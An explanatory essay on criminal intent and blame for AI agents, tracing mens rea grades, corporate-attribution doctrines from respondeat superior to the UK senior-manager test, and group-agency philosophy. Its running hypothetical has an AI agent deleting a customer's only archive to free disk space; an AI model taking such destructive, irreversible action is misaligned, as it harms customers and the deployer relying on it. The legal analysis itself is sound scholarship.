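# Can AI systems be blamed for what they intend, as corporations sometimes are?

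## What intent is, and why blame depends on it

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. Courts apply that rule to people, and American courts also apply it to companies, even though a company has no brain. AI agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and they raise the question of whether the rule could also apply to them or to the companies that build and use them.

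In a hypothetical case, a hosting company uses an AI agent to look after its machines. A server stops, and an employee tells the agent to get it running again. The disk is full, so the agent finds a large folder, deletes it to free space, and restarts the server. The folder was the only copy of a customer's archive.

It is unclear whether anyone meant that to happen. The employee wanted a working server. The hosting company had given the agent permission to delete files, but had no particular files in mind. The company that trained the underlying model had never heard of the customer. The agent did pick the folder, but people dispute whether it meant the customer any loss, or can mean anything at all.

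### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Lawyers divide a crime into the forbidden conduct (*actus reus*, or guilty act) and the state of mind behind it (*mens rea*, or guilty mind). *Mens Rea*, a report for the US Congress (Foster, 2021), cites scholars who date the maxim that a crime requires both to about a thousand years ago. For most of that time, the mental element was poorly defined. A commission that Congress created in 1966 found 78 terms for states of mind in the main federal criminal title alone, with no consistent pattern.

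The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote in 1962 for states to copy, replaced this tangle with four grades of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Congress never adopted the scheme, but many states did in whole or part, and the Supreme Court consults it. The Code was written with people in mind, so it is easiest to start with a human technician in the agent's place. In each version below, he deletes the same folder to restart the same server, and only his state of mind about the customer's loss changes.

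If he has a grudge against the customer and picks the folder to hurt them, the loss is his "conscious object", in the Code's phrase, and he acts with purpose.

Suppose instead that he has no grudge and would rather the customer came to no harm, but has read the backup log and knows that no other copy exists. A person who is aware that a harm is "practically certain" to follow acts with knowledge, even if he regrets the harm. Justice Elena Kagan used two drivers to illustrate the difference between purpose and knowledge in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court opinion that FindLaw reproduces. One driver steers at a neighbour he hates. The other is fleeing a crime and would prefer a clear road, but sees a pedestrian ahead and keeps going. On the least favourable reading, the agent resembles the second driver, because it causes harm while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with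 the victim.

Now suppose the technician has not read the log. He strongly suspects that no copy exists, the log is open on his screen, and he closes it because he would rather not find out. This is wilful blindness, which courts often treat as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe it highly probable that a fact is true and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An appliance maker had copied a rival's deep fryer, which it bought abroad, where the fryer had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him about the copying. This was a civil suit, but the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. The Code is a little stricter on defendants. It doesn't require deliberate avoidance, and it treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge unless the person actually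 believes the fact does not exist.

If he suspects only a modest but real chance that nobody backed the folder up, and in his hurry deletes it anyway, he is reckless. The Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave. The line between recklessness and knowledge is not sharp, and Foster reports that some critics find it unclear where a "substantial risk" ends and a high probability begins.

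*Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on criminal liability and AI, describes a Californian case that is closer to the agent's, because the defendant herself did not touch the victim. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs. She had been warned about them repeatedly, knew of some thirty incidents, and admitted that she was not strong enough to control them. She walked them unmuzzled through her building until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the courts then argued over how much she had to have known. California's Supreme Court decided that she had to have been aware that her conduct endangered another person's life, and the dogs' intent played no part in its test.

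In the last version, the technician never thinks about backups, though any competent colleague would have checked. He is negligent because he *should* have been aware of the risk. "Guilty mind" is an odd name for this, since he never thinks about the harm, and a prosecutor can prove negligence without showing what he was thinking. If he had checked and the log had wrongly listed a backup, he would meet none of the four grades. Even then, courts can convict people of a few strict liability regulatory offences on the act alone.

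The Code applies its grades separately to the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. The technician deletes the folder on purpose in every version, but his state of mind about the customer's loss ranges from purpose down to nothing. We therefore can't say whether he acted on purpose without specifying whether we mean the deletion or the loss. This distinction matters a good deal for AI, because it is easy to treat "the agent issued the delete command deliberately" as if it meant "the agent deliberately destroyed the customer's records".

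### Cause, liability, blame and punishment

If lightning had wiped the same disk, it would have caused the loss, but nobody would have blamed it. Causing a harm is thus the least demanding of four things that people tend to confuse when they ask who is responsible.

Legal liability means having to answer for the harm in court, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. If the technician is careless at work, his employer may have to pay for the harm, even if it chose and trained him well. Someone can also deserve blame without being liable. A colleague who sees the wrong folder on the technician's screen and stays silent because he dislikes the customer deserves blame. He may well have committed no crime, though, because under the Code a failure to act is a crime only where the offence expressly covers it or the law imposes a duty to act.

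Fitness for blame means having the capacities needed to deserve it, and acting intentionally may not be enough. A four-year-old can delete a folder on purpose, to see what happens, but sensible adults would not hold the child to account as they would the technician. People disagree about what the child lacks, but possibilities include understanding why the act was wrong and being able to act on that understanding.

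Punishment is a further step, in which the state deliberately imposes a hardship on someone for an offence. If a developer retrained the agent, or the hosting company switched it off, purely to prevent another accident, that would not be punishment.

The four did not go together in another case from the Just Security guide, in Tempe, Arizona. A self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors saw "no basis for criminal liability" for the car company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Neither the car's role in the death nor the charge against the driver settles how much blame the system's designers deserved.

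There are two reasons to base blame on intent. The first looks backward, at how much regard a person showed for others. The technician with a grudge wants the customer to suffer a loss, while the reckless one is merely willing to risk it, and we blame them differently for that. Kagan made a similar point in *Borden* when, in the summary by The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's news site, she described recklessness and negligence as "insufficient concern with a risk of injury". The second reason looks forward, at how the law guides behavior. Foster quotes the legal scholar Stephen Morse, who holds that criminal law works by guiding the conscious actions of people who can understand its rules, so punishing anyone who cannot is unfair. Both reasons are hard to apply to an AI agent, because it is unclear whether an agent can have any regard for people or whether a threat of punishment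 could guide it.

### Three things "intent" can mean

Because nobody can read minds, courts infer intent from outward evidence. The Third Circuit's *Mental States*, a chapter of model jury instructions from a US federal appeals court, directs jurors to consider what the defendant said, did and failed to do. They may conclude that he intended the natural and probable consequences of his acts, but they do not have to. English law has the same rule in section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*. For the technician, the evidence might be the commands he typed, whether he opened the log, and what he told a friend that evening. His motive is also evidence, but it is separate from his intent, and wanting to rescue the server would not by itself clear him.

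"Intent" can mean three things. It can be an inner state, for which conduct is only evidence. It can be a pattern in behaviour, as in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining and predicting a thing by the goals it seems to have. Or it can be a status that the law assigns regardless of any inner state. In the contract case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), for example, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer.

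Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, build a general theory on such examples. They argue that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a report on anyone's inner life, and that the useful question is when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. This seems right for contracts, but the criminal law rules they rely on do not go that far. Section 8 requires a jury to decide whether the defendant "did intend or foresee" the result, which makes little sense if there is no fact to find. *Global-Tech* likewise requires the defendant's actual belief, not what a reasonable person would have believed. Their better evidence from criminal law is that courts assign employees' knowledge to the company.

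The three senses call for different evidence when the subject is an AI agent. To test for a pattern, one could block the deletion and see whether the agent tries another way to free the space. An inner state is harder to establish. It could be a *functional intention*, a state that selects means, persists despite obstacles and guides action, whether or not the agent feels anything. Only legislators and judges can confer a legal status, and no experiment could show that an agent already has it.

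### What an AI agent is, and who stands behind it

An agent is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that a company (the *developer*) has adjusted through training until it produces useful text in response to text. Each running copy of the model is an *instance*, with its own conversation or task history. Thousands of instances can run at once, and the one that deletes an archive at night usually shares no memory with the one that answers the customer's complaint in the morning.

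The *deployer* is the company or person that puts the model to work, here the hosting company. It writes standing instructions and decides which tools the agent may use. The *user*, here the employee, supplies the task. The model outputs only text, but a surrounding program runs the commands in that text and feeds the results back as more text, repeating this until the task is over. Many models also produce *written reasoning*, or a chain of thought, before they act. In the archive case, the model might write that the disk is full and that one folder takes up most of it. A note like that in the technician's diary would give a prosecutor good evidence of what the technician meant to do. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model's written reasoning deserves the same trust.

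*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, points out that agents of this kind can do many things that would be crimes if a human did them. Yet it is not obvious how they could be defendants under the Code, which defines an act as a "bodily movement" and a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. And if nobody at the developer or the deployer foresaw the deletion or should have foreseen it, there is a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which blame seems due although no human meets the conditions for it.

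Prosecutors have already run into this problem. In April 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), announced an inquiry into ChatGPT's exchanges with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said. He conceded that it is not a person, Newsday reported, and OpenAI said it was not responsible for the shooting. Uthmeier's office subpoenaed the company's policies on users' threats, its internal training materials and its organisational charts. Prosecutors would look in such records for evidence of a guilty mind, either in individual people or in the company. They may struggle to find it, because helping someone commit a crime normally requires intending that the crime succeed, and Just Security's guide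 notes that this is difficult to show for a product with so many legitimate uses.

There are three main positions on where the blame should go. One is that an AI system could itself deserve blame, if it has enough of whatever makes people, and perhaps companies, fit to be blamed. This is a claim about what the system deserves, and someone could accept it while opposing legal personhood for machines.

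Others hold that AI systems have no intentions that matter and that only humans can deserve blame. Ayres and Balkin (2024) provide a legal basis for this view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They worry that rules requiring intent could let people escape liability by acting through software that has none, and they would apply objective standards of conduct instead. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, they write that the programs "are not the responsible actors".

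The remaining position relies on *attribution*, a legal rule that treats one party's act or state of mind as another's. Gervais and Nay would attribute an agent's conduct to the humans or companies it acts for, without making the agent a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a related legal fiction for tracing culpability through AI systems. The strongest form of attribution covers purposes as well as acts. The hosting company would then count as having deleted its customer's archive in order to free disk space, even if nobody there had thought of doing so.

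## How the law finds a guilty mind in a company

English and American judges long held that only a company's members, not the company itself, could commit a crime. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) traces how they abandoned this view in stages. Courts first convicted companies of failing to do things the law required, then of acts that were crimes regardless of state of mind. American prosecutors did not regularly charge companies with crimes that require a guilty mind until the early twentieth century. Courts then had to decide where in a company to look for that mind, and they still disagree.

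### Any employee's mind

American federal courts use a rule called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". If an employee or agent commits a crime while doing the company's work, and means at least partly to benefit the company, both the act and the state of mind count as the company's. Courts had long used this rule to make employers pay for their workers' wrongs. The Supreme Court approved its use in criminal cases in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909).

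Railways at the time had to publish their freight rates and charge every customer the same. The New York Central's published rate for shipping sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter to refund five cents per hundred pounds on sugar shipped to one Detroit dealer, who might otherwise have shipped it by water. A jury convicted the company and its assistant traffic manager on six counts. The judge fined him $6,000 and the company $108,000.

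All the evidence of intent concerned people. The trial judge told the jurors they could infer a guilty purpose from secrecy, and pointed to a letter marked private and confidential and to repayments made by bank draft instead of direct cheque. Once the jury had found that members of staff had guilty intent, the law attributed that intent to the railway. The Supreme Court described this as "only a step farther" than the civil rule. It also borrowed a treatise writer's argument that if a company can level mountains and run trains, it can intend to do so. The Court could have relied on the statute alone, because Congress had written the attribution rule into it, but its reasoning was broad and federal courts now apply the rule to crimes generally.

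The rule covers employees far down the hierarchy. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the company's antitrust conviction because a hotel's purchasing agent had threatened a supplier with a boycott, although his superiors had told him not to. Diamantis gives a stranger example, *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1998), in which a company's lobbyist cheated the company out of money and used it for illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. The court thought the company looked "more like a victim than a perpetrator", but upheld the charges because the lobbyist might also have had some muddled idea of helping his employer.

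The rule has an equally large gap. If five employees each do a small, innocent part of something that would be a crime if one person did it all, there is no guilty mind to attribute to the company. Diamantis argues that this was rare when most companies had a handful of owners running them, but has become common as companies have grown.

### The directing mind

English courts traditionally looked for a guilty mind only among the people at the top of a company. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In September 1969, a poster in the window of a Tesco shop in Northwich offered giant packets of Radiant washing powder for 2s 11d instead of 3s 11d. The discounted packets had run out the evening before, and an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the manager. A pensioner had to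 pay full price and complained. The manager's record book for that morning read "All special offers O.K.", but he had not checked the shelf.

The prosecution did not have to prove that Tesco meant to mislead anyone, but Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The case therefore depended on whether the shop manager legally counted as Tesco. He ran a shop with about 60 staff, but Tesco had hundreds of shops, and he ranked below a branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and the board. The Lords held that he was another person. Tesco had set up a proper system and he had failed to follow it, so the company was not guilty.

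The speeches in *Tesco* became the basis of a general test for crimes that require a guilty mind. Under this test, a company has a guilty mind only if someone who counts as its "directing mind and will" has one. According to *Corporate Prosecutions*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the High Court held in a 2018 case against Barclays that a person, even a director, counts only if they have full discretion to act independently of the board in the matter at hand.

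Under this test, a company can escape conviction because it is large. In a small firm, the owner who makes the decisions also deals with the customers, so the owner's guilt is the firm's. In a supermarket chain, the people who deal with customers are several levels below anyone whose guilt counts as the company's. Some politicians objected at once. Hansard (1971), the record of debates in Parliament, quotes an MP protesting that nobody had expected a large concern "to escape simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister replied that the Act still protected shoppers.

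Sixteen years later, a British ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness in the company "from top to bottom", but an attempt to prosecute the company for manslaughter failed. Diamantis presents this as a failure of the American rule, *respondeat superior*. That is a mistake, because the prosecution was in England, where the company could be guilty only if a person who counted as its directing mind was guilty. His broader point still holds, because on his account no employee at any level had been careless enough for manslaughter, so the prosecution would have failed under the American rule too.

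Judges loosened the test once, in *Meridian Global Funds Management v. Securities Commission* (1995). The case came before the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from New Zealand. An investment company's chief investment officer had secretly used its money to buy a large stake in a listed firm. New Zealand law required anyone with such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew about it, but the company's board did not know. Lord Hoffmann held that the company knew because the officer knew. He said that judges should ask whose knowledge a particular statute was meant to count as the company's, instead of always looking for a directing mind. A disclosure law would be useless if a company could avoid disclosure by keeping its board uninformed. This approach was sensible, but it made the answer depend on the statute, and English courts did not treat it as a general replacement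 for *Tesco* in criminal cases.

### The senior manager

Parliament eventually made companies criminally liable for the acts of people lower in the hierarchy. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty when a "senior manager" committed one of a list of economic crimes, such as bribery, false accounting or money laundering. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 repealed that section and, since 29 June 2026, has applied the same test to every criminal offence throughout the United Kingdom.

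A senior manager is someone who, whatever their job title, plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or "a substantial part" of the company's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. If a senior manager commits an offence within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company commits it too. According to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), the *Tesco* test survives alongside the new one, and the reason for the change is that companies are becoming larger and more complex.

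Much now depends on what counts as a substantial part. *One way or another* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports that the test depends on an activity's importance as well as its size, and that under prosecutors' guidance on a similar definition, a regional manager would count if the region were important enough. Tesco's shop manager very probably still wouldn't qualify, since he ran one shop among hundreds, but his regional director might.

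The new rule is harsher than the American one in one respect, because it does not require the manager to have meant to benefit the company. Tesco won more or less by showing that it had reasonable procedures in place, but Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, warns companies that this is no defence under the new rule. It is no defence under the American rule either.

British law allows that defence only for a different kind of offence, called "failure to prevent". Since September 2025, a large organisation commits a crime if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to stop this or could not reasonably have been expected to have any. Prosecutors need not show that anyone in management knew about the fraud. The company can therefore be convicted without any finding about its own state of mind, but the conviction is for a lesser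 offence than the fraud itself.

### Adding up what employees know

All these rules fail when the guilty knowledge is spread among several people. American courts have occasionally responded by adding together what each person knew.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew well over $10,000 in cash, split into parts just under $10,000 each. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and the bank did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, another a second part and someone else the rest, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank, which appealed, arguing that the instruction punished it for poor internal communication. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that companies divide up duties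 and information, so a company's knowledge of an operation is the total of what its employees know about it.

Elliott describes the case and its aftermath in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay for the University of Chicago Law Review's website. He reports that most federal appeals courts have accepted the doctrine in some form, but courts rarely apply it. One reason is that a company can be convicted under it even if nobody there did anything wrong. In his example, an employee of a tax preparer files a return without knowing that a figure is false. A colleague who knows it is false is out sick that day. Under the broad version of the doctrine, the company has knowingly filed a false return.

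Another difficulty is that employees' partial knowledge can be combined into knowledge of the whole, but their innocent aims do not add up to a guilty one. The bank's offence had to be wilful as well as knowing, so the jury also had to find something such as flagrant indifference to the reporting rules across the organisation. In a civil fraud case in 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to combine the innocent knowledge of several employees into a guilty state of mind. Prosecutors seldom need to combine employees' knowledge, because *respondeat superior* lets them rely on any one guilty employee. This may have been true even in the bank's case, since Elliott notes that some of the tellers probably knew they were breaking the rules.

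Some lawyers would therefore confine the doctrine to companies that were wilfully blind and kept employees apart so that nobody would have all the facts. Elliott finds this confused, because a company that knows everything its employees know between them can hardly be avoiding the truth. He would ask instead whether the company had built checks that could pick up the information the law required. The bank had staff who saw the withdrawals, but its procedures only flagged single transactions above $10,000. The tax preparer would escape liability if it normally passed such information on and one person had made a mistake. This is a better test, but it is about how the company was organised rather than what it knew.

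### Intent in the system itself

Australia has gone furthest in this direction. Its federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness through its "corporate culture", which covers attitudes, policies, rules and practices in the company or the relevant part of it. They can show that the culture encouraged or tolerated the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. An employee, agent or officer must still have done the forbidden act, but prosecutors can prove the company's fault without finding a guilty person. Similarly, for negligence, the Code lets a court judge the conduct of all the employees taken together, a rule made for cases like the ferry.

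Prosecutors have seldom used the culture provisions. Parliament excluded them from some of the most important business statutes, and "culture" is vague and hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. Proving a bad culture also doesn't show that the company meant to do a particular thing; the Code attributes that intention to the company by legal rule.

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a theory called *systems intentionality*. On her account, a company forms and carries out its intentions through its systems, policies and practices, much as a person's plans guide what they do. To find out what the company intended, a court should work out what its system was set up to do and how it ran in practice. Suppose a financial firm charges customers every month for advice and has no step for checking that they received any. The court does not need to find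 an employee who decided to charge for nothing, because the billing system charges customers whether or not they receive advice. If a system works only when certain facts are true, a company that runs it can also be taken to know those facts.

Australia's highest court, the High Court, decided a case of this kind in *Productivity Partners v. ACCC* (2024). A college used recruiters to find students for online courses, which the students paid for with government loans. As safeguards, staff phoned new students to check that they wanted to enrol, and before students became liable for the debt, the college withdrew any who had never logged in. In 2015, with enrolments falling, it dropped both safeguards. Many people then owed money for courses they never started. The Court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably.

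Some of the judges drew on Bant's work in their separate opinions, and the case suits her theory because the central wrong was the college's change to its own procedures. It is weaker support for using the theory in criminal law, because it was a civil case about unconscionable conduct, which does not always require proof of intent. A senior executive also knew what the system was likely to do, and the Court held him personally liable for his knowing part in the wrong.

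### Judging a company as we judge a person

Diamantis proposes a simpler change for American courts. Jurors would infer a company's state of mind from its conduct and the circumstances, as they already do with a human defendant. They would treat the company as a single actor and ask which state of mind most likely explains its conduct, without asking which employee knew what.

As evidence that jurors could do this, he cites cognitive science research suggesting that people use the same psychological mechanisms to judge the minds of groups and individuals. We say that a company "wanted to hide" a defect without asking who wanted to. He avoids the question of whether companies really have minds and says that his proposal does not depend on the answer.

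That is convenient for a court, but jurors' readiness to attribute a state of mind to a company does not show that it has one. People also see intentions in storms and printers, and a large company that has caused a terrible accident is easy to blame. A human defendant at least has a state of mind that exists independently of what the jury infers from conduct. Diamantis may be right that his method would give fairer verdicts than *respondeat superior* in cases like Sun-Diamond, but fairer verdicts would not show that jurors had discovered a state of mind in the company.

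### The same facts under each doctrine

Suppose the hosting company from the deleted-archive example has no AI agent yet. A clerk selling a storage plan reads from a script and tells customers that the company copies their files every night. The storage manager has stopped the nightly copies to save money and assumes someone has changed the script. When customers lose files and complain, staff follow a policy that the finance department wrote years ago for a different product. They send a voucher, close the complaint and do not tell the sales desk. This goes on for a year. The offence is knowingly making a false statement to a customer to make a sale.

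In the original case, the clerk does not know the statement is false, and the manager does not know anyone is still making it. The table compares this case with three variations. In the first, the clerk learns that the statement is false but keeps making it, partly to help the company meet its targets. In the second, the manager learns what the script says and tells the clerk to keep using it. In the third, the clerk again lies knowingly, but the company has a good policy of passing complaints to the sales desk at once and disciplining staff who mislead customers. The clerk evades the policy by hiding the complaints.

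| Doctrine | Nobody knows both facts | The clerk knows | The manager knows | The clerk knows, despite a good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Directing mind (*Tesco*) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Senior manager (section 250) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if storage is a substantial part of the business | Not guilty |
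| Collective knowledge, broad version | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Australian corporate culture | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Systems intentionality | Arguable | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Diamantis's proposal | Arguable | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |

Under *respondeat superior*, the verdict depends on what one clerk knows, and the quality of the company's policy makes no difference. Under the English tests, the clerk's knowledge hardly matters, but if the company were large, it could face a separate charge of failing to prevent the clerk's fraud. The good policy would help the company against that charge, and also under the Australian provisions and the two scholars' proposals, which depend mainly on how the company was run.

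The hardest case is one in which nobody knows both facts. A prosecutor using Bant's theory would say that the company paid out vouchers for lost files for a year while promising that files could not be lost, and that its procedures kept the two facts apart. The defence would say that this was an unplanned mess, caused by an old policy and a new product. That sounds more like negligence than knowledge, and the offence requires knowledge. The defence would look weaker the longer the company kept the arrangement going after complaints came in, but it is not clear at what point a badly designed system amounts to a guilty mind.

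### The innocent shareholder

The railway in *New York Central* argued that all this was an unjust fiction. It said that its board had not authorised the rebates and could not lawfully have authorised a crime, and that a fine would be paid by shareholders who had done nothing wrong and had never had a hearing. The legal scholar John Hasnas thinks the railway should have won. In *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz* (2010), he argues that punishing one party for another's crime is contrary to the basic values of Anglo-American criminal law, and that courts should abandon corporate criminal liability altogether.

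The US Supreme Court replied with an argument from deterrence. Laws against rebates had not worked while only individuals faced punishment, because the individuals acted on the company's behalf and the company kept the profits. Fining the company took away its reason to let them give rebates. Fines do hurt shareholders, but the shareholders had also gained from the extra business. They also lose money when a company pays damages, and few people consider that unjust.

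This answers the complaint about shareholders well, but it does less to justify talk of a guilty mind, because a large civil penalty would also take away the profit, as some economists of law have proposed. *Respondeat superior* may even weaken deterrence. Critics whom Diamantis cites point out that a company has less reason to spend money on compliance if it will be guilty anyway whenever an employee breaks the rules, and that it may prefer not to collect information that prosecutors could use. Diamantis defends corporate criminal law by arguing that deterrence is only one of its purposes. The law also expresses condemnation and tries to match punishment to fault, and neither makes sense without some idea of what the company intended. He concedes that the traditional notion of desert, which rests on the special moral status of human beings, does not apply well to companies. Whether they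 can deserve blame in some other way is partly a philosophical question.

Another reply is that the idea of a single guilty person is the real fiction. Large organisations often act through routines, targets and divisions of labour that no individual chose as a whole. Elliott takes an example from the economist Dan Davies, who studied frauds around the 2008 financial crisis. Bank executives set profit targets that honest trading could not meet and underfunded the departments that were supposed to catch dishonesty. Nobody had to tell the traders to conspire. If that is how the fraud happened, an account that mentions only the traders leaves out much of the explanation.

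This reply supports only the doctrines that judge a company by its systems, as Bant, Elliott and the Australian Code do in different ways. It does not support *respondeat superior* or section 250, which assign one person's state of mind to the company however the rest of the company was run. Those rules have to be justified by deterrence, and they are fictions in the sense that the railway complained of, though useful ones.

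### Whether anyone has to be guilty

*Respondeat superior*, the directing-mind test, *Meridian* and section 250 all require one human being who had the state of mind in question, though they differ on how senior that person must be. The failure-to-prevent offences also require someone to have committed the underlying crime. Collective knowledge requires only that several people each knew some of the facts, and all of them may be innocent. Under the Australian culture provisions, systems intentionality and Diamantis's proposal, a company can be at fault even if none of its staff is guilty of anything, though the Australian Code still requires one of them to have done the act.

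The difference is easy to overlook in ordinary corporate cases because investigators can usually find somebody who knew. In the deleted-archive example, they might find nobody, and a prosecutor could not then use section 250, because it defines a senior manager as "an individual" and only a program chose the folder.

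## Whether a company can deserve blame in its own right

Some of these doctrines would let a court convict a company in which nobody was guilty, but a conviction doesn't show that the company deserved blame. Some philosophers think a well-organised company can have intentions of its own and deserve blame for them, beyond any blame its staff deserve. Others think that blaming a company is a loose way of blaming people, or a mistake.

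Anyone who wants to blame the ferry company for the Zeebrugge disaster has to show that the company had whatever blame requires. One argument is that the company must deserve blame because no individual seemed to deserve it on the scale of the disaster, and there would otherwise be a responsibility gap. The philosopher Christian List believes that companies can deserve blame, but he rejects this argument in *Group Responsibility* (2019). We do not look for a culprit when a freak coincidence turns a crowd in a town centre into a stampede, so the ferry disaster may also have left a responsibility gap, even if that is unwelcome.

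### From many acts to one intention

Peter French, an American philosopher, tried to show that a company can deserve blame in its own right in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He began by noting that one event can have several true descriptions. When a director raises her hand at a meeting, she moves her arm, casts a vote and perhaps helps a company to enter a new market. She may intend the event under one description and not another, just as the technician in the archive case meant to delete a folder but not to ruin a customer.

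French argued that a company's *internal decision structure* allows us to describe what its staff do as the company's own intentional act. The structure consists of an organisation chart, which shows who may decide what, and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. In his example, three executives at the oil company Gulf have many reports from their subordinates and must decide whether the company should join a uranium cartel. Each may have a private reason for voting yes, such as pleasing the chairman. But if they follow the company's procedures and the decision carries out its established policy, then on French's account Gulf joins the cartel intentionally and for reasons of its own.

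French's account captures something that a list of private motives would miss, because knowing that three people wanted to please a chairman does not explain what the cartel was for. The account works less well for companies that do not operate as their organization charts suggest, and for crimes, which hardly any official policy permits. The New York Central could have said that secret rebates were against its rules. French can reply that the policy a company follows in practice matters more than its written policy.

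A harder problem is that rules like these can determine what counts as a company's act without giving the company a mind. The rules of football make a ball crossing a line count as a goal, but they don't give the match intentions.

### The board that contradicts itself

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit offer a better reason to think that a company's views can be its own. Suppose the hosting company's board must decide whether to stop keeping a second copy of customers' files. The three directors agree that the company should stop if and only if it cannot afford the copy and the files would be safe without it. They vote as follows.

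| | Is the copy unaffordable? | Would files be safe without it? | Should we stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brook | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the board holds, by majority vote, that both conditions for stopping are met and that it should not stop. Pettit called this problem the *discursive dilemma*, building on a puzzle that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager had described in courts with several judges.

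The board could vote only on the last question and keep the copy, but the majority's answers to the first two questions would then contradict its decision. Or it could vote only on the first two questions and let the answers settle the third. The company would then stop copying files although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List gives a more extreme case, in which a court may hold someone liable for breach of contract only if three conditions are met. Each of the three judges thinks a different condition is not met and accepts the other two, so no judge would find the defendant liable. But a majority accepts each condition, so a court that votes on them one by one must find the defendant liable.

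List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting to any procedure that accepts every combination of consistent individual opinions, gives all members equal weight, and decides each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone. If the questions are connected as the board's are, some combinations of opinions will leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete judgments. A group can avoid this only by relaxing one of those requirements, for example by letting its answers to some questions determine its answers to others.

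Real boards seldom take all the votes in one evening, but the problem also arises when votes are months apart. The board might decide in January that the copy is unaffordable and in March that the files are safe, and then find in June that most directors oppose scrapping the copy. *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (Shoemaker 2019) sets out Pettit's view that a group with a mission has to keep its decisions in line with earlier ones, or nobody will be able to rely on it. So the board will either follow its earlier votes or change one of them. List and Pettit infer in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group able to do this "has to develop a mind of its own".

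They say that the company's attitudes *supervene* on its members' contributions, meaning that they cannot change unless something changes among the members. But we cannot infer the company's view on a question from the members' views on that question alone. Suppose Brook and Chen had answered no to everything. The directors would still have opposed stopping by two to one, as before, but this time the company would keep the copy, because both conditions would have failed.

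A spreadsheet could apply that rule, though, and nobody would say it has a mind. The directors can also manipulate the rule. If Brook foresees the result, he can pretend to think the copy is affordable, and the company will keep it. To explain why the company keeps it, we need to know Brook's plan, which we would miss if we treated the board as one mind. Irina Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, adds that List and Pettit cannot justifiably conclude from a voting paradox that a new entity exists. We could just as well say that the members failed to form a group view, or that they agreed to accept whatever the procedure produced.

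Spiegel is right that the theorem by itself proves nothing about minds. List and Pettit have a better case if they rely on a company's ability to correct conflicts between its commitments, rather than on its voting rule. A company that notices and repairs such a conflict is acting as a person with a mind does, unlike a crowd, although it is the company's directors who notice the conflict.

### Three conditions for fitness for blame

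A company would need more than a mind to deserve blame, since a cat has a mind and we do not hold it responsible. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit set three further conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. The agent must face a normatively significant choice, one in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. It must have the understanding and evidence to judge its options in those terms. And it must have enough control to choose between them.

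If the hosting company can make choices at all, it clearly faces a significant one when it considers scrapping the second copy. For a company to be able to choose, List requires only that it have something like beliefs about the world, something like goals, and the ability to act on the goals in light of the beliefs. He accepts that we can interpret even a thermostat as meeting these requirements.

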